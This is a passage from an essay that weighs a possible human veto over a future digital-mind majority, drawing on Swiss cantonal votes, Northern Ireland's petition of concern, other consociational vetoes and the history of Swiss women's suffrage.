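A group can be small without always losing. In *Patterns of Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) accepts that excluding a minority from power is less objectionable if majorities and minorities change places. Calhoun did not think alternation was a safeguard, because each new majority would have the same urge to abuse its power.

The Swiss record mostly supports Lijphart. A few cantons nearly always win or lose, but many others, such as Geneva, Vaud and Bern, have been on both sides. Voters within every canton also disagree with one another, and they can move to another canton.

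Humans and digital minds might instead form opposing blocs that clash repeatedly over questions such as who gets the electricity, who pays taxes and how many new minds anyone may create. Humans could then overrule much larger majorities than the narrow ones the cantons have stopped. They might also use their veto several times a year, whereas the cantons have used theirs ten times since 1848.

Cyprus is a closer precedent than Switzerland in this respect. Its 1960 constitution divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, two communities with fixed membership, and let the Turkish Cypriots, who were less than a fifth of the population, block important laws. The two sides quarrelled over taxes and local government, among other things, and fighting broke out in December 1963. The veto was only one cause, since many people on both sides had wanted a different state from the start.

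Whether humans would always be outvoted also depends on which digital minds people create. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society should prefer minds whose overall preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population. If developers followed this advice, humans could be outnumbered and still often win votes, so the veto would cause little trouble but also be little needed. Humans would need it constantly if developers ignored the advice, and Lijphart's critics expect a veto to fail under those conditions. Defenders of the veto can reply that people buy insurance against events they hope to avoid, and that a majority drafts its proposals more carefully when it knows a minority can stop them.

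### Which interests are vital

A majority could vote to take resources from humans for reasons it sincerely considers fair, even if digital minds are not hostile. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. They write that when energy is scarce, this would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds.

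Bostrom and Shulman add that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening at their usual rate, but on the timescale of fast digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. They conclude that human security requires extremely stable peace and social protection. Both arguments make it plausible that some human interests would be vital.

However, people do not reserve a veto for vital interests unless the rules require it, and the Swiss double majority has no such rule. None of the ten blocked measures threatened the survival of anyone in the small cantons, though several would have reduced the cantons' powers. In the surveys of 1994 and 2020, the side that won through the cantonal majority cared less about the outcome than the side that lost.

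Northern Ireland shows how heavily a veto can be used. Under the peace agreement of 1998, any 30 of the 108 members of its Assembly could sign a "petition of concern" against a bill, without giving a reason. The bill then needed substantial support among both unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Haymond reports 7 petitions between 1998 and 2003 and 118 between 2011 and 2016, on subjects that included same-sex marriage, welfare reform and the conduct of individual members. Reform of the petition was one of the main demands in the negotiations before the Assembly reopened in January 2020, after three years without a government.

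### Whether votes are enough

Calhoun's claim that votes cannot protect a minority is strongest where the national majority decides everything. In Switzerland, the cantons decide many matters themselves. The French-speaking cantons have often lost national votes, but they still run their own schools in French. Valais could not stop the building land law of 2013, but it kept its own parliament, taxes and courts.

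Haymond regards this kind of self-government as the main restraint on vetoes, since groups have less to block when they decide sensitive matters for themselves. Humans could likewise run their own towns, schools and hospitals and fund them with their own taxes. A digital majority could repeal that autonomy, so humans would still need a veto over changes to it, but that veto would not apply to most laws about digital minds.

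Self-government would not be enough for resources that both populations use. Each canton can run its own schools, but humans and digital minds would draw on the same electricity and land. On these subjects Calhoun's argument is hard to answer, because a majority that also chose the judges could interpret any written guarantee as it liked.

### What blocking costs

The Swiss veto has done little harm to most people, since most of the blocked measures came back in some form. It has done much more harm to a few, such as the foreigners who grew up in Switzerland and are still waiting for the easier naturalisation that the cantons blocked in 1994.

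A human veto could harm the majority far more than the cantonal veto does. If Shulman and Bostrom's figures for energy were right, each month of human life that a veto secured might take the energy needed for 120 months of digital life. If digital minds were replaced as quickly as Shulman and Bostrom expect, a few years' delay could outlast every mind that the blocked measure was meant to help. So the premise that a veto does the majority little harm is believable only if humans can block few decisions.

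Calhoun thought that deadlock would not last. He pointed to juries, where twelve people have to agree on a verdict and nearly always do, and argued that the fear of anarchy would push the groups in a society even harder to compromise. This works only if a standstill hurts both sides, as it would have in Switzerland if the federal taxes had expired after the defeat of 1970. Where the old law continues, as it did for schools after 1973, the side that blocked the change has little reason to bargain.

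His other main example was the Polish parliament, in which every member had a veto. It lasted in this form for more than two centuries, and he blamed its end on powerful neighbours who had manipulated the election of Poland's kings. But he admitted that the need for unanimity made their intrigues easier, which weakens his defence. If 4.5 million humans could block an amendment, a group of digital minds could defeat other digital minds by persuading only those humans.

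### Equal minds, unequal votes

Under the two-bloc rule, a digital mind's vote would carry much less weight than a human's. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. These principles are mainly meant to stop digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste, and a rule that weights votes by kind of mind looks like a step toward creating one.

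They also write that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. For example, a state might limit the political power of copies made illegally in large numbers, so that nobody gains by making them. This is a good reason to restrict mass copying for votes, but a weaker one to reduce the voting power of a digital mind that nobody created for political purposes.

Supporters of a human veto can point out that democracies already accept unequal votes, as Switzerland does in its cantonal count. But a Swiss voter's weight depends on where they live, and a Zurich voter can move to a smaller canton, while a digital mind could not become human. Haymond mentions a similar objection to vetoes for named ethnic groups, which some lawyers consider incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty.

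A better reply is that the digital bloc could also veto whatever most of its members opposed. But a mutual veto helps the side that likes the existing law much more. If digital minds enter the political system as property that companies can delete at will, their own veto would do nothing to change that status, and the human veto would preserve it, putting humans in the position of Calhoun's slaveholders. The basic rights of digital minds therefore have to be settled before any human veto begins, or exempted from it.

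### When Swiss men decided on women's votes

Until 1971 only men decided who could vote in Swiss federal matters, and they kept women out. Rielle (2010), in *«Der Staat, das ist der Mann»* ("the state is the man"), traces the first request in parliament for women's suffrage to 1913. The government put the matter off for almost forty years, then declared in 1951 that the municipalities and cantons should give women the vote first.

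Women could not vote, but they had some leverage. The government wanted to make civil defence compulsory for them, and campaigners threatened to discredit the proposal under the slogan "no duties without rights". Nine days before the civil defence vote of 1957, the government presented an amendment on women's suffrage. Both chambers approved it by large margins, partly because some opponents hoped that a defeat in the popular vote would end the debate for years.

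Opponents said that women did not want the vote, although women had supported it in all four cantons that held consultative votes among them in the 1950s. They also feared the consequences of women outnumbering men. On 1 February 1959, 66.9% of the men who voted rejected the amendment to give women the federal vote, according to the cantonal results in Bundesamt für Statistik's *Bundesbeschluss über die Einführung des Frauenstimm- und -wahlrechts in eidgenössischen Angelegenheiten*. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, 4.9% voted yes. Only Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva accepted the amendment, so it lost by 19 cantonal votes to 3.

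Vaud introduced women's suffrage for cantonal matters the same day, and nine more cantons had followed by early 1971. Pressure also came from abroad. According to *Das Ende der Männerdemokratie* ("the end of men's democracy", Rielle 2010), the government planned in 1968 to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation, because Swiss women could not vote. Women's organisations protested, and in 1969 the Council of States blocked accession until the government dealt with the reservations. Parliament then passed a new amendment without opposition.

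On 7 February 1971, 65.7% of the men who voted accepted the amendment giving women the federal vote, and the cantons approved it by 15½ to 6½. A comparison with the Bundesamt für Statistik's table for 1971 shows that support had risen by more than 21 percentage points in every canton since the 1959 vote. If support had been ten points lower everywhere, 55.7% would still have voted yes, but the cantons would have split 11 to 11 and defeated the amendment. That would have been the largest popular majority the cantons had ever overruled.

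The cantons did not cause the defeat of women's suffrage in 1959, since most male voters also rejected it. The case is evidence about any electorate that decides whether to admit others. Men kept women out of federal votes for twelve more years, and women could only wait, protest and look for allies. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, women could not vote in cantonal matters until 1991, after the Federal Supreme Court ruled in their favor. A veto could not have given them this right, because a veto only blocks decisions and they needed a new one.

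The men's fear of being outvoted also proved largely mistaken, because women and men do not vote as opposing blocs. They do sometimes differ, as they did over the responsible business initiative. If men had kept a separate veto in 1971, they could have blocked that initiative even if a majority of cantons had approved it.

Defenders of a human veto can answer that women were never going to multiply a hundredfold in a few years, as digital minds could. This difference is real, and it can support the veto. Calhoun claimed that a state can safely give more people the vote if numbers alone do not decide everything. Copying could not weaken the veto of a separate human bloc, so humans could accept digital voters without fearing for their own protection, and would not need a further veto over who joins the digital bloc.

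### Narrower vetoes

Many of the objections are weaker against a limited veto. Haymond compares arrangements in five countries, and the table also includes a veto that expires, which none of the five has.

| Form of veto | Example | Can it stop a decision for good? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any subject | Northern Ireland | Yes, unless both communities give enough support | Members use it in ordinary disputes |
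| Listed vital interests | Kosovo, North Macedonia | Yes, on the listed subjects | The list may leave out something vital |
| Any subject, with a court as referee | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Yes, if the court finds a vital interest at stake | Everything depends on who appoints the judges |
| Delay | Belgium | No | A determined majority can wait |
| Expiring veto | None of the five | Only until it expires | It may lapse when the minority needs it most |

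Kosovo's list has eight entries, including language, education, religious freedom and local elections. Laws on these subjects need a majority of the members who vote and a majority of those in seats reserved for minorities. Haymond found little information on how the rule works in practice and takes this as a sign that nobody abuses it, but that is weak evidence. A list would at least answer the complaint about Northern Ireland, because it would keep humans from blocking laws that concern only digital minds.

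Someone has to decide whether the list covers a law. In North Macedonia, a committee of seven Macedonians, seven Albanians and five members of smaller groups settles such disputes by majority vote, so neither large group can decide alone. Humans and digital minds could copy this if they can agree on members whom neither side controls.

In Belgium, three-quarters of the members of a language group in either chamber of parliament can trigger the "alarm bell" procedure by signing a motion that explains why a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. The government, in which the two main language groups have equal numbers, then has 30 days to recommend a solution before parliament votes again. By 2020 members had used the procedure only twice. But the delay would work badly between humans and digital minds. For a digital mind running at a thousand times human speed, 30 days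 would last about 82 subjective years, while humans would barely have time to organise a campaign.

The three-quarters threshold is more useful. In a bloc of 9 million humans, it would require 6.75 million no votes instead of 4.5 million. Haymond argues that a group whose vital interests are truly in danger should easily meet a high threshold. In the last four Swiss defeats, no canton reached 75% against. A human veto would therefore be much harder to use for ordinary disagreements, though it would fail if clever persuasion swayed more than a quarter of the humans.

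A veto that expires would suit a period in which nobody knows how digital minds will behave. But the digital majority could let it lapse if both blocs had to renew it, and it would in effect be permanent if humans could renew it alone. It would be better to end the veto only once another protection had been shown to work, for example after a court that both sides trust had ruled against the digital majority several times and the majority had obeyed.
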